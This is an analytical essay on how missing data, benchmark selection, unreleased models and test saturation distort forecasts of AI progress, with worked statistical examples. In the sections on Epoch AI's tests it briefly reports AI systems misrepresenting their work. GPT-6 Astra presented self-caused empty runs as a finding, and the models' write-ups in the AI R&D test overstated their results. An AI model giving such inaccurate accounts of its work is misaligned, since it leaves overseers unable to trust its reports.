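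### Missing not at random

Missing scores can bias a table's average when they are missing because of how high or low they were, or would have been. Statisticians call such data missing not at random. If scores were missing purely by chance, the remaining ones would still give an unbiased average, though a less precise one.

If six models released over a year score 40, 37, 50, 46, 58 and 55 on a benchmark, in that order, and developers publish a result only when it beats the best rival's, the scores of 37, 46 and 55 never appear. A frontier fit produces the same curve either way, because it uses only 40, 50 and 58. The hidden scores matter more to methods that use every model, such as the percentile curves of Zhang and colleagues or the second step of the method that Pimpale and colleagues used.

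The rule also makes a plateau hard to recognize. If the next five models all fail to beat 58 and their developers don't publish the scores, the series ends. It would look the same if everyone had lost interest in the benchmark while models kept improving.

Leaving out whole benchmarks does more damage. Suppose the best score rises by 20 points a year on five benchmarks and by 5 points a year on five others, for an average gain of 12.5 points. If developers publish results for all five fast benchmarks but only one of the slow ones, because small gains are less useful for marketing, the average gain over the six visible benchmarks is 17.5 points, which is 40% too high. Each of the six trends is still correct, so checking individual scores or curves would not reveal the error.

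In general, if *s* is the yearly gain on a benchmark and *r* is the probability that its results get published, then

$$\text{average published gain} = \bar{s} + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,s)}{\bar{r}}$$

where bars mark averages over all benchmarks. In the example, *r* is 1 for the fast benchmarks and 0.2 for the slow ones, so its average is 0.6. The covariance is 3, and 3/0.6 gives the 5 extra points. If *r* and *s* were unrelated, the covariance would be 0 and the average would be right even in a table that was 96% empty. The fill rate alone therefore does not show how biased a picture of general progress is. That depends on why the cells are empty.

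Some evidence suggests that results are not missing at random. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell well behind Claude Opus 4.6 on three benchmarks that its developer had not reported. Developers also highlight different benchmarks, so they can choose favorable ones. Some organizations are missing altogether. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) calls this the "benchmark-silence problem" and acknowledges that its comparison omits or underrepresents organizations that publish no technical reports, however capable their models are.

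*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested whether models look stronger on the benchmarks that leading developers report, as they should if developers trained for those benchmarks or reported only their good results. It split benchmarks into those for which a leading developer had published a result at least once and those for which none had, then estimated each model's ability separately from the two groups. The differences between the two estimates were not much larger than those from random splits, so the test found little evidence of either effect.

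This is good evidence against a large effect on how strong models appear, but it has two limits. A benchmark counted as reported if it had even one published result, so the reported group includes benchmarks that most developers ignored. A benchmark that nobody ran on current models contributes to neither estimate, so the test could miss the kind of gap in the ten-benchmark example.

### Predicting the missing scores

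The gaps would matter less if the known scores could fill them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a program called BenchPress to try this. It converts percentages to log-odds, puts all benchmarks on a common scale, and predicts the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \mu + a_m + c_b + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

Here μ is the overall average, *a* is how far the model's known scores lie above or below it, and *c* is the corresponding difference for the benchmark. The last two terms are the two factors, for which each model has two numbers, *u*, and each benchmark has two weights, *v*. The program sets *u* and *v* so that the formula matches the known scores as closely as possible.

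To test the two-factor method, the researchers hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with 10 for guessing the benchmark's average. Using more than two factors made predictions worse in a similar test. One factor measures general ability, and models that rank higher on it tend to score higher on all 133 benchmarks. The other separates long texts and coding from web research and competition mathematics.

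So a forecaster can often estimate a model's missing score on a well-covered benchmark. But half of these estimates are off by more than 4.6 points, and an error of about that size was enough to move the date in the hand-worked forecast by months.

The claim that two factors describe AI ability in general has weaker support. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two factors explain more than 90% of the variation in blocks of the table that have no missing cells, but these blocks are small. The block with the most benchmarks covers 13 benchmarks and only six models. After subtracting each benchmark's average, six models can vary in at most five independent ways, so it is not very surprising that two factors explain most of the variation.

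The program's results for new models also look better than they are. The researchers tested the program on 27 models, fitting it only to models released earlier and revealing some of each new model's scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one revealed score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. But they counted the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. For a model with 21 scores, ten of them revealed, the median of all 21 errors is the smallest error among the 11 real predictions.

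A larger problem is that every test used scores that someone had chosen to publish. Suppose a model's true scores are normally distributed around the level that its ability implies, with half of them within 4.6 points of it (a standard deviation of 6.8). If the developer publishes only the scores above that level, a method fitted to them will predict about 5.4 points too high. Half of its errors on other published scores would still be smaller than 3 points, because the published scores lie closer together than the full set. The method would therefore look more accurate than one fitted to and tested on all the scores, but it would overestimate the unpublished ones by almost 11 points on average.

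Real developers are surely less strict than this. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tried their program on HELM, a leaderboard whose operators run the tests themselves, so developers do not choose which results appear. The median error there was a reassuring 2.9 points, but guessing each benchmark's median gave an error of 4.1 points, so the program improved on that guess by less than it did on the main table. A direct test would be to pick empty cells at random, run those models on those benchmarks, and compare the results with the predictions.

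The researchers found that prediction errors were larger for benchmarks with few scores, for models with few scores, and for new models when only old ones were available for comparison. Forecasters would most like to know about models whose strengths resemble no other model's, but the researchers warn that the program cannot reliably predict how those models will score.

### Missing computing power and few sources

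Forecasting from computing power requires knowing how much of it went into training each model and how well the model performs. Costa set out to build such a forecast, found that the data did not support it, and published an audit of the data instead. The audit covers 62 models up to August 2026, of which 27 are closed (available only through their developers' services) and 35 have downloadable weights. For each model, Costa looked for an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon.

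| Models | Both known | Only computation known | Only time horizon known | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 7 | 1 | 19 | 27 |
| Downloadable weights | 0 | 35 | 0 | 35 |

Computation is known for 43 models and the time horizon for 26, but only seven models have both. A line drawn through those seven points would include no model with downloadable weights and no closed model from 2026, because the sample has no computation figure for any of them. Costa concludes that a forecaster should not treat these gaps as random, since they depend on the developer, the kind of access and the date. For example, if developers have found ways to get more ability from the same computation, the models that would show it are the ones with no computation figure.

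Costa also counted where the results came from. METR's time horizon measurements supplied 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results (73.2%). Economists measure this kind of concentration by adding up the squares of each source's share, which gives 0.542 here. Although 16 sources appear at least once, the results are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally large sources (the inverse of 0.542).

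Results from one source can share errors. If the errors of *n* results all have correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent results. With 52 results and a correlation of just 0.1, that is between eight and nine. A fault in METR's tasks could raise or lower many time horizons together, and the scatter around the trend line would not reveal it.

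METR's 73.2% share consists of 52 results because the audit counts both a 50% and an 80% time horizon for each of 26 models. Counting each model once would lower the share to 26 of 45, or 58%. Costa, the audit's only author, also chose the models partly because they had the records that the planned forecast needed, and states that the percentages describe this sample and not the whole field. The thousands of scores in the BenchPress table, for example, come from many more sources. The audit does show that little data remains once a forecast needs two particular facts about the same model, and that forecasts based on long tasks depend heavily on METR.

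### Models the public cannot use

Some models are missing because their developers have not released them, or have released them only to a few customers. OpenAI released o3 four months after demonstrating it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, and about two months later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. These delays are minimum estimates of how far the public frontier trails the internal one, because a developer can test and use a model before announcing it. No one regularly publishes data on the full delay.

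If the delay is constant, it affects only the level of a trend. Let *F*(*t*) be the ability of the best model in existence at time *t*, and let *L* be the delay before the public gets a model that good. The public frontier is then *F*(*t* − *L*), the same curve moved to the right. If the delay changes over time, the slope of the public curve becomes

$$F'(t-L)\,(1-L')$$

where *L*′ is how fast the delay grows. If it grows from two months to five within a year, *L*′ is 0.25 and public progress looks a quarter slower than it is. If developers start to release models sooner, the public curve is too steep for a while.

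A delay also makes any change in pace show up later. If progress inside the companies doubles in speed, the public curve steepens only after *L* has passed. From then on, the same delay hides twice as much progress as before.

The absence of unreleased models from the public record is a problem for some forecasts but not others. Someone forecasting what customers will be able to buy should use release dates and can ignore unreleased models. For someone worried about what a company might do internally with its best model, the public record is always out of date. Unequal access to computing power can further widen the gap between what companies and the public can do with AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Peter Wildeford's rough guess that companies run their own models with about 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users do.

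### METR's look inside Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR was able to measure progress using much of the missing data. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It saw scores for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR therefore relied on Anthropic's measurements but was not limited to the ones Anthropic chose to publish.

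The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per model. METR compared how fast that number rose before and since October 2025. The last column below converts each speed-up into the time Anthropic now takes to make what used to be a year's progress.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up | Months per earlier year of progress |
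|---|---|---|
| AECI, main estimate | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| AECI, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 8.0 to 4.3 |
| AECI, other reasonable ways to analyze the data | 1.1 to 2.9 | 10.9 to 4.1 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 | 6 |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 | 9.2 to 4.0 |

The choice of analysis affects the estimate even more than statistical noise does. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no speed-up. The estimate is also a ratio, so it depends as much on the earlier rate of progress as on the recent one. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's warning that the result could have been inflated by Anthropic's unusually slow growth in the earlier period, or by models tuned too closely to the benchmarks. For instance, if the earlier rate was actually a quarter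 higher than measured, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to 1.5.

METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. In informal polls, some employees put AI's contribution as high as a factor of 12, but METR gave these polls little weight. METR is more confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration.

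According to Mowshowitz, including recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Both values lie well inside the confidence interval, so the change means little. Mowshowitz argues that the shape of the trend matters more. The internal models continue the steeper trend, which makes it hard to defend the view that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept the same pace. The public models alone would be consistent with that view.

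If there was only a single jump, Anthropic's models would improve over the next year at their earlier rate. If the faster pace continues, they would improve by 1.9 times as much.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's judgment. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that this information could accelerate other AI developers, which is plausible because a competitor would also learn a lot from figures that would help a forecaster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

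Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what readers can lose when a company publishes only part of its evidence. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with all of this, but it would also have been consistent with a factor of 1.4. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those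 models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Internal data also have gaps. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of what Anthropic wrote about its index when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, notes that few models and tests appear in both the internal and the public data, which weakens the link between the two. Most available benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so its place on the index was uncertain. METR found in November that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated. It also limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, because the scores might not reflect progress on broader, less clearly defined work.

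## Kinds of work that benchmarks leave out

METR's caution about broader, less clearly defined work applies to almost every benchmark forecast. A trend in scores measures performance on the tasks in the tests, and test builders have practical reasons to prefer some tasks to others.

### How a task becomes a benchmark

Many models have to attempt the same benchmark task under the same conditions, so the task must be cheap to run and self-contained. The model gets everything it needs in the prompt or a folder of files, and never has to wait for a delivery or ask a colleague to clarify an instruction. Someone or something must also check the result, and a program does this far more cheaply than an expert. Mathematics and coding meet these requirements well. As Baack and colleagues note, annual competitions supply ready-made mathematics problems, and programming has fixed languages and testing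 procedures.

Grading time is a strong reason to choose tasks that a program can grade. At Epoch AI's usual 16 runs per model, six models produce about 19,000 answers to the GPQA Diamond questions, and a program can check them against the answer key. Epoch AI has also tried six models on 11 tasks from its own office. If an expert needed an hour to judge each result, grading one attempt per model at each task would take 66 hours.

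Automatic checks may also miss much of what makes work good. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. If maintainers kept rejecting half of the passing changes, an increase in the published score from 40% to 80% would mean that the share of changes they would accept rose only from 20% to 40%.

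Benchmarks also leave out some tasks because of their difficulty. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks often compare cutting-edge models with past models instead of with people. Tasks that every model solves, or that none will solve for years, are useless for that comparison. The remaining tasks are the ones models are about to learn, which helps explain why scores on new benchmarks rise so steeply.

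Benchmarks leave out a lot of work that is hard to standardize, score or repeat. Choosing a research direction takes judgment, and years may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good. Running a one-year project with a team is hard to standardize because each model would need the same colleagues, customers and interruptions, and measuring how long people take would mean employing some for a year. Some work also starts with an unclear goal. A client who asks for a good chart may work out what that means only after seeing a bad one, but a benchmark has to define success in advance, which removes that part of the task. Physical work such as nursing or repairing a boiler needs a body, and a tester can't reset a hospital ward as easily as a folder of files.

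Even a favorable assessment of current AI can leave this work out. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that this definition excludes the physical world, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

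### The subjects of popular tests

Five tests of general knowledge and reasoning are especially popular with developers. In 2025, 74.5% of the release announcements that Baack and colleagues surveyed highlighted at least one of them. Their questions cover the following subjects:

| Test | Largest subjects | Smallest subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | mathematics 41%, biology and medicine 11% | engineering 4% |
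| GPQA Diamond | chemistry 47%, physics 43% | biology 10% |
| MMLU-Pro | mathematics 11%, physics 11% | history 3%, computer science 3% |
| MMLU | science, technology and mathematics 33% | social sciences 21% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | engineering 26%, science 23% | humanities and social sciences 9% |

Baack and colleagues also pooled all the questions and found that 30.4% were about science, including mathematics, and 3.1% about art and design. Large tests dominate these pooled figures, which makes the tests look more balanced than they appear to readers of announcements. GPQA Diamond, the most popular test among Western developers, supplies less than half a percent of the pooled questions. If the five tests are weighted equally, about half of the material is mathematics and science.

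The 15 most popular benchmarks also cover a narrow range of work. In the survey's classification, ten test mathematics at least in part, three test coding, and the other two test factual recall and the ability to follow instructions.

A rise on GPQA Diamond is therefore evidence that models have become better at answering hard chemistry and physics questions. It is much weaker evidence about biology, because only about 20 of the 198 questions are on that subject. For a model that gets 80% of such questions right, the biology score would have a standard error of about nine points. A rise also doesn't show that a model could run a laboratory. Humanity's Last Exam states that a high score on its benchmark would not alone suggest an ability to do research autonomously.

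Even within a subject, the size of a rise in score is hard to interpret. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores reliably show which of two models is better but not how much better. A small rise in score could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse, so a steady gain of ten points a year on a test need not mean steady progress in anything else.

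### METR's update of November 2026

METR has tried to include more of the work that benchmarks leave out, using longer and more open-ended tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November. METR now estimates that the horizon on its time-horizon tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year.

Newsroom America describes two of the judgment tasks on which models did worse, both relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

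The result on arguments is easier to interpret because it includes a human comparison. "Useful to METR" is a demanding standard that many proposals from competent people would presumably also fail. Both results show that models with a fast-growing time horizon can still be weak at work their developers very much want to automate. But each was measured at a single point in time, so neither shows how fast the models are improving at judgment.

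### Epoch AI's tests of real work

For its October 2026 test, Epoch AI used tasks that its staff do regularly, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and a rubric listed the requirements a human employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model.

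Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, whereas a human designer made a simple one.

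Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. All the outputs would have needed revision. However, Epoch AI removed basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Including it as a twelfth task with a score of 100% would have raised a simple average over tasks to about 68%. Repeatedly removing such tasks would make successive scores understate progress.

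In a second round on 17 November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others, and none met the employee standard. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 had just reached a record 174 on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, higher than the earlier trend would have predicted. So a model can score higher on benchmarks than forecast and still fail to do a colleague's job unaided.

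Failing the standard twice does not show that the models stood still, though, because a strict pass mark hides gradual improvement. Suppose a task has ten independent requirements and a model meets each with the same probability:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 88% | 28% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a task has ten independent requirements, raising the share a model meets from 65% to 80% adds ten points to its rate of finished tasks, while raising it from 80% to 95% adds 49. A forecaster who tracks only finished tasks would see almost no change for a long time and then a sudden rise. Real requirements are not independent, since a model that misunderstands a task fails several at once, but results from a sales benchmark by the software company Rox fit the pattern. EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI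 Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) reports that most leading models averaged 85% to 91% on the benchmark's 36 tasks but fully completed only about 30%. With ten independent requirements per task, those averages would imply completion rates of 20% to 39%.

### A test of inventing a training method

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a method for training AI models that worked as well as one people had recently found, which the two had never seen. Each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated what they had done.

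The models had a clear goal and could measure their progress towards it, because the gain from a training method is a number, yet they found little of the improvement. A task can be easy to grade and still hard for AI, so a forecaster who sorts work only by whether a computer can grade it will misclassify tasks that depend on a new idea.

The test is also hard to repeat. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task, but their training data already included information about the human method, so their results can't be compared with those of the first two. Testing each new generation requires a discovery too recent to be in its training data, so the test is useful for assessing models at one point in time but poor for tracking trends.

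### Why checkable tasks may exaggerate progress

The main argument that benchmarks give a biased picture of AI progress is based on how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a reward strengthens whatever led to success. This method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check each answer, but it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Tasks that can be checked automatically are also easier to turn into benchmarks. If models improve fastest on these tasks, benchmarks over-represent the fastest-growing abilities, even when every score is accurate and every developer publishes every result.

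In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Saying that the gap is widening is a stronger claim than saying that models are currently worse at open-ended work. They also call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, although the chart measures software engineering tasks. Lawyers and managers also work at computers, but that alone is a weak reason to expect the same doubling time for their work.

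### Reasons to expect wider progress

Abilities that nobody tests may still improve along with those that benchmarks measure. Scores on known benchmarks largely rise and fall together, and the ranking of models carries over to some less typical tests. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the leaders in Epoch AI's October work test, were also near the top of its benchmark index. AI-generated images, which people must judge by eye, have improved too. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), US adults recognize pictures from early versions of the image generator Midjourney as artificial about 71% of the time, but pictures from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

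The correlation is far from perfect, even between two subjects that computers can grade. Lee splits the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra has a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. If progress is this uneven between mathematics and programming, a forecaster should expect larger differences between programming and negotiation.

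New benchmarks keep extending the range of tested work. All 12 strategic planning benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' survey date from 2025, and during that year developers highlighted tests of agents more and mathematics and coding less. The newest tests imitate whole jobs. In ORGWorld, models work through simulated nine-hour days in which their responsibilities change and they must follow an organization's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The best results are too high to support a general claim that AI cannot handle a changing workday.

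Even when a benchmark covers many fields, the choice of fields affects the trend it shows. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design and AI research, created with the help of 14 specialized partners. The best model at launch scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticizes two other broad benchmarks, GDPval and Agents' Last Exam, for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. GDPx's developers prefer fields where they expect AI to matter most, and deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance.

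Choosing tasks from the most valuable fields is a sensible way to follow the most valuable uses of AI. But if developers also focus on those fields, the benchmark will favor work where AI improves quickly, and its trend will overstate progress across the economy as a whole. Sampling tasks from the whole economy has the opposite weakness, because it gives weight to work that nobody may pay an expensive model to do. A new benchmark also can't support a trend until several generations of models have been tested on it.

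Benchmarks can also understate what models do. In a single prompt, Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to create something that would impress his readers. It produced a video with a twist ending, and he saw creativity and judgment in the result. This is an anecdote from someone who had early access and chose which result to show, but no mathematics or chemistry exam would have revealed the ability. Average scores also hide the value of rare successes. A model that made a scientific breakthrough in one attempt out of a hundred would score 1% on a test of breakthroughs, but it could still change a field if someone could recognize the one good result.

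### A fixed delay or slower growth

If AI is worse at open-ended work than at checkable tasks, forecasters also need to know whether it trails by a fixed time or improves more slowly. If it trails by a fixed time, the trend on checkable tasks overstates its ability at open-ended work but has the right slope. If it improves more slowly, the slope is too steep as well.

Let *D* be the doubling time on checkable tasks. A fixed delay of *L* months keeps the ratio between the two time horizons at 2^(*L*/*D*). If open-ended work instead has a longer doubling time *D*′, the ratio keeps growing:

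$$\text{ratio}(t) = \text{ratio}(0)\cdot 2^{\,t\,(1/D\,-\,1/D')}$$

Suppose the horizon is 16 hours on checkable tasks and half an hour on open-ended ones. This 32-fold gap could mean that open-ended tasks lag checkable ones by a fixed 18 months, or five doublings, or the gap could be widening.

| Kind of work | Today | In one year | In two years | Reaches 160 hours in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable, doubling every 3.6 months | 16 hours | 161 hours | 1,625 hours | 12 months |
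| Open-ended, 18 months behind | 0.5 hours | 5 hours | 51 hours | 30 months |
| Open-ended, doubling every 7.2 months | 0.5 hours | 1.6 hours | 5 hours | 60 months |

The two assumptions about open-ended work imply the same AI performance today, but their forecasts of when AI will manage a month's work differ by two and a half years. A single round of testing therefore can't show which assumption is right. METR's judgment tasks, Epoch AI's 65% and the failed attempts at a training method all have this limitation, and are evidence of a gap in level.

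Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At a success rate of 80%, he estimates that the time horizon based on benchmark results is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends would imply. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it should have slightly more than doubled.

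Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the internal figures with those of the best model from any developer. About three quarters of that gap disappears when the internal and benchmark figures are for the same model. The benchmark horizons were reconstructed from a general index, not measured by testing those models on METR's tasks.

A more serious objection, which Naam lists among the replies to his post, is that real requests sometimes lack essential information or have no solution. If 15% of requests are impossible in this way, a model needs to solve 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. That raises the required odds of success from 4:1 to 16:1. On METR's logistic curve, a model whose 50% horizon is five times its 80% horizon would then appear to have an 80% horizon a fifth as long as it should be. With 19% impossible tasks, the horizon would shrink by a factor of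 32, which is almost the whole gap for OpenAI. With 20% or more, the model could not reach 80% at any task length.

A constant share of impossible tasks would lower the internal horizon by the same factor at every date, which would explain why the horizon is shorter but not why it grows more slowly. In the same example, though, a rise in the share from 15% to 17% would cut the measured horizon almost in half, enough to hide most of a real doubling. The share could easily rise that much if employees began to give better models messier requests. The four months of internal data therefore suggest that models improve more slowly on real work, but they are weak evidence of how much more slowly.

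The training argument also implies that models will improve faster on checkable tasks, since developers can train them more effectively on those tasks. How much faster depends on how much of the skill carries over to other work. Some work outside the usual tests is also improving quickly. For example, people can no longer tell that some pictures are AI-generated, and Epoch AI has handed chart-making to a model. Neither example provides a growth rate that a forecaster could compare with METR's.

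Better evidence would come from giving old and new models the same secret set of open-ended tasks and having the same people grade the results without knowing which model produced them. If the time horizon for open-ended work doubled half as fast as the horizon for checkable work, the ratio between the two would grow only 1.5-fold in four months but 3.2-fold in a year. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's working speeds would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3. Changing the people who supply the comparison times between rounds could introduce an error of that size, which would be larger than the four-month change in the ratio but smaller than the one-year change.

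## How benchmarks fill up, fail and are replaced

Testing old and new models on the same secret tasks works only as long as the tasks stay secret, sound and hard enough. Most benchmarks lose at least one of these properties within a few years. A new version or a successor then replaces the benchmark, usually with a different scale, and forecasters have to decide how to continue the trend.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

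Humanity's Last Exam tested each proposed question on leading models of the time and normally kept it only if the models failed. This leaves plenty of room for scores to rise, but it also makes the first scores lower than they would be on an unfiltered test of the same material.

Suppose the best current model can answer 300 of 1,000 proposed questions, and the organizers keep the other 700. Its score on the finished test is 0% by construction. If later models can answer everything it could and more, a model that would score *p* on the full pool scores

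$$\text{filtered score} = \frac{p - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

on the test, where *p*₀ is the 30% that the filter removed.

| Best model | Score on the full pool | Score on the filtered test |
|---|---|---|
| When the test is built | 30% | 0% |
| One year later | 45% | 21% |
| Two years later | 60% | 43% |
| Three years later | 75% | 64% |

The score rises by about 21 points a year on the filtered test, compared with 15 on the unfiltered one. Both scores end at 100%, so the one that starts lower has to rise faster. Converting the scores to log-odds does not remove the difference. Between the first and third years, the filtered score rises by 0.94 logits a year and the unfiltered one by 0.65.

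Luck also causes a false rise at the start, because models do not answer the same way every time. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 questions are beyond the model and it gets each of the other 400 right half the time. Removing the questions it answers correctly on one attempt leaves about 800. The model can still answer 200 of these half the time, so it scores 12.5% on a second attempt without having improved. Keeping only questions that it fails four times in a row would lower its score on the next attempt to 2%, but would also remove more of the easier questions.

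The trend in scores on the filtered questions is the right one for predicting scores on Humanity's Last Exam, as long as it excludes the models used to filter the questions. It is misleading as a measure of how fast AI is acquiring academic knowledge in general.

### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 5% to 97.6%

FrontierMath shows how quickly a hard benchmark can fill up. 量子位 (QbitAI), a Chinese technology outlet, recounts its history in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI and more than 60 mathematicians launched the benchmark in November 2024 because older mathematics tests no longer separated the leading models. When reasoning models began to solve more of the new problems, Epoch AI added a fourth and hardest tier in July 2025. Most Tier 4 problems came from professors and postdoctoral researchers, who spent weeks on a small research project and turned the result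 into a question with a checkable answer.

| Date | Model | Version | Published score | Score if 40% of version 1 was unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | best at launch | 1 | about 5% | 8% |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 13% | 21% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 19% | 31% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | 31% | 52% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 38% | 63% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 87.8% | – |
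| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97.6% | – |

The scores for GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro come from Epoch AI's own tests, which it describes in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, on its page documenting version 1, and in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The January figure comes from *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026), which does not name the tier but gives the previous best as 19%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's score on Tier 4. The last two scores come from the launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so the source and the version change at the same point.

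Version 2 has 43 problems, two public and 41 private. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the private problems. With so few problems, a disagreement over just one changes a score by about 2.4 percentage points. This is the difference between the 90.2% that 量子位 gives for Claude Fable 5 and the model's other reported score of 87.8%.

GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who created the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. The share of problems that some AI has solved at least once differs from the best score, and it rises with the number of attempts even if no model improves. For example, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems in total.

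### When a test no longer separates the best models

A logistic curve allows for a score that levels off near 100%, but scores near the ceiling contain very little information about the pace of progress. On a test with 41 problems, going from 20 to 21 correct answers adds 0.10 to the log-odds, while going from 39 to 40 adds 0.72. At the pace of the hand-worked example, one more correct answer would represent less than a month of progress in the middle of the curve and about six months near the top. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so a forecaster who works in logits has to leave it out or replace it with an arbitrary number such as 99%.

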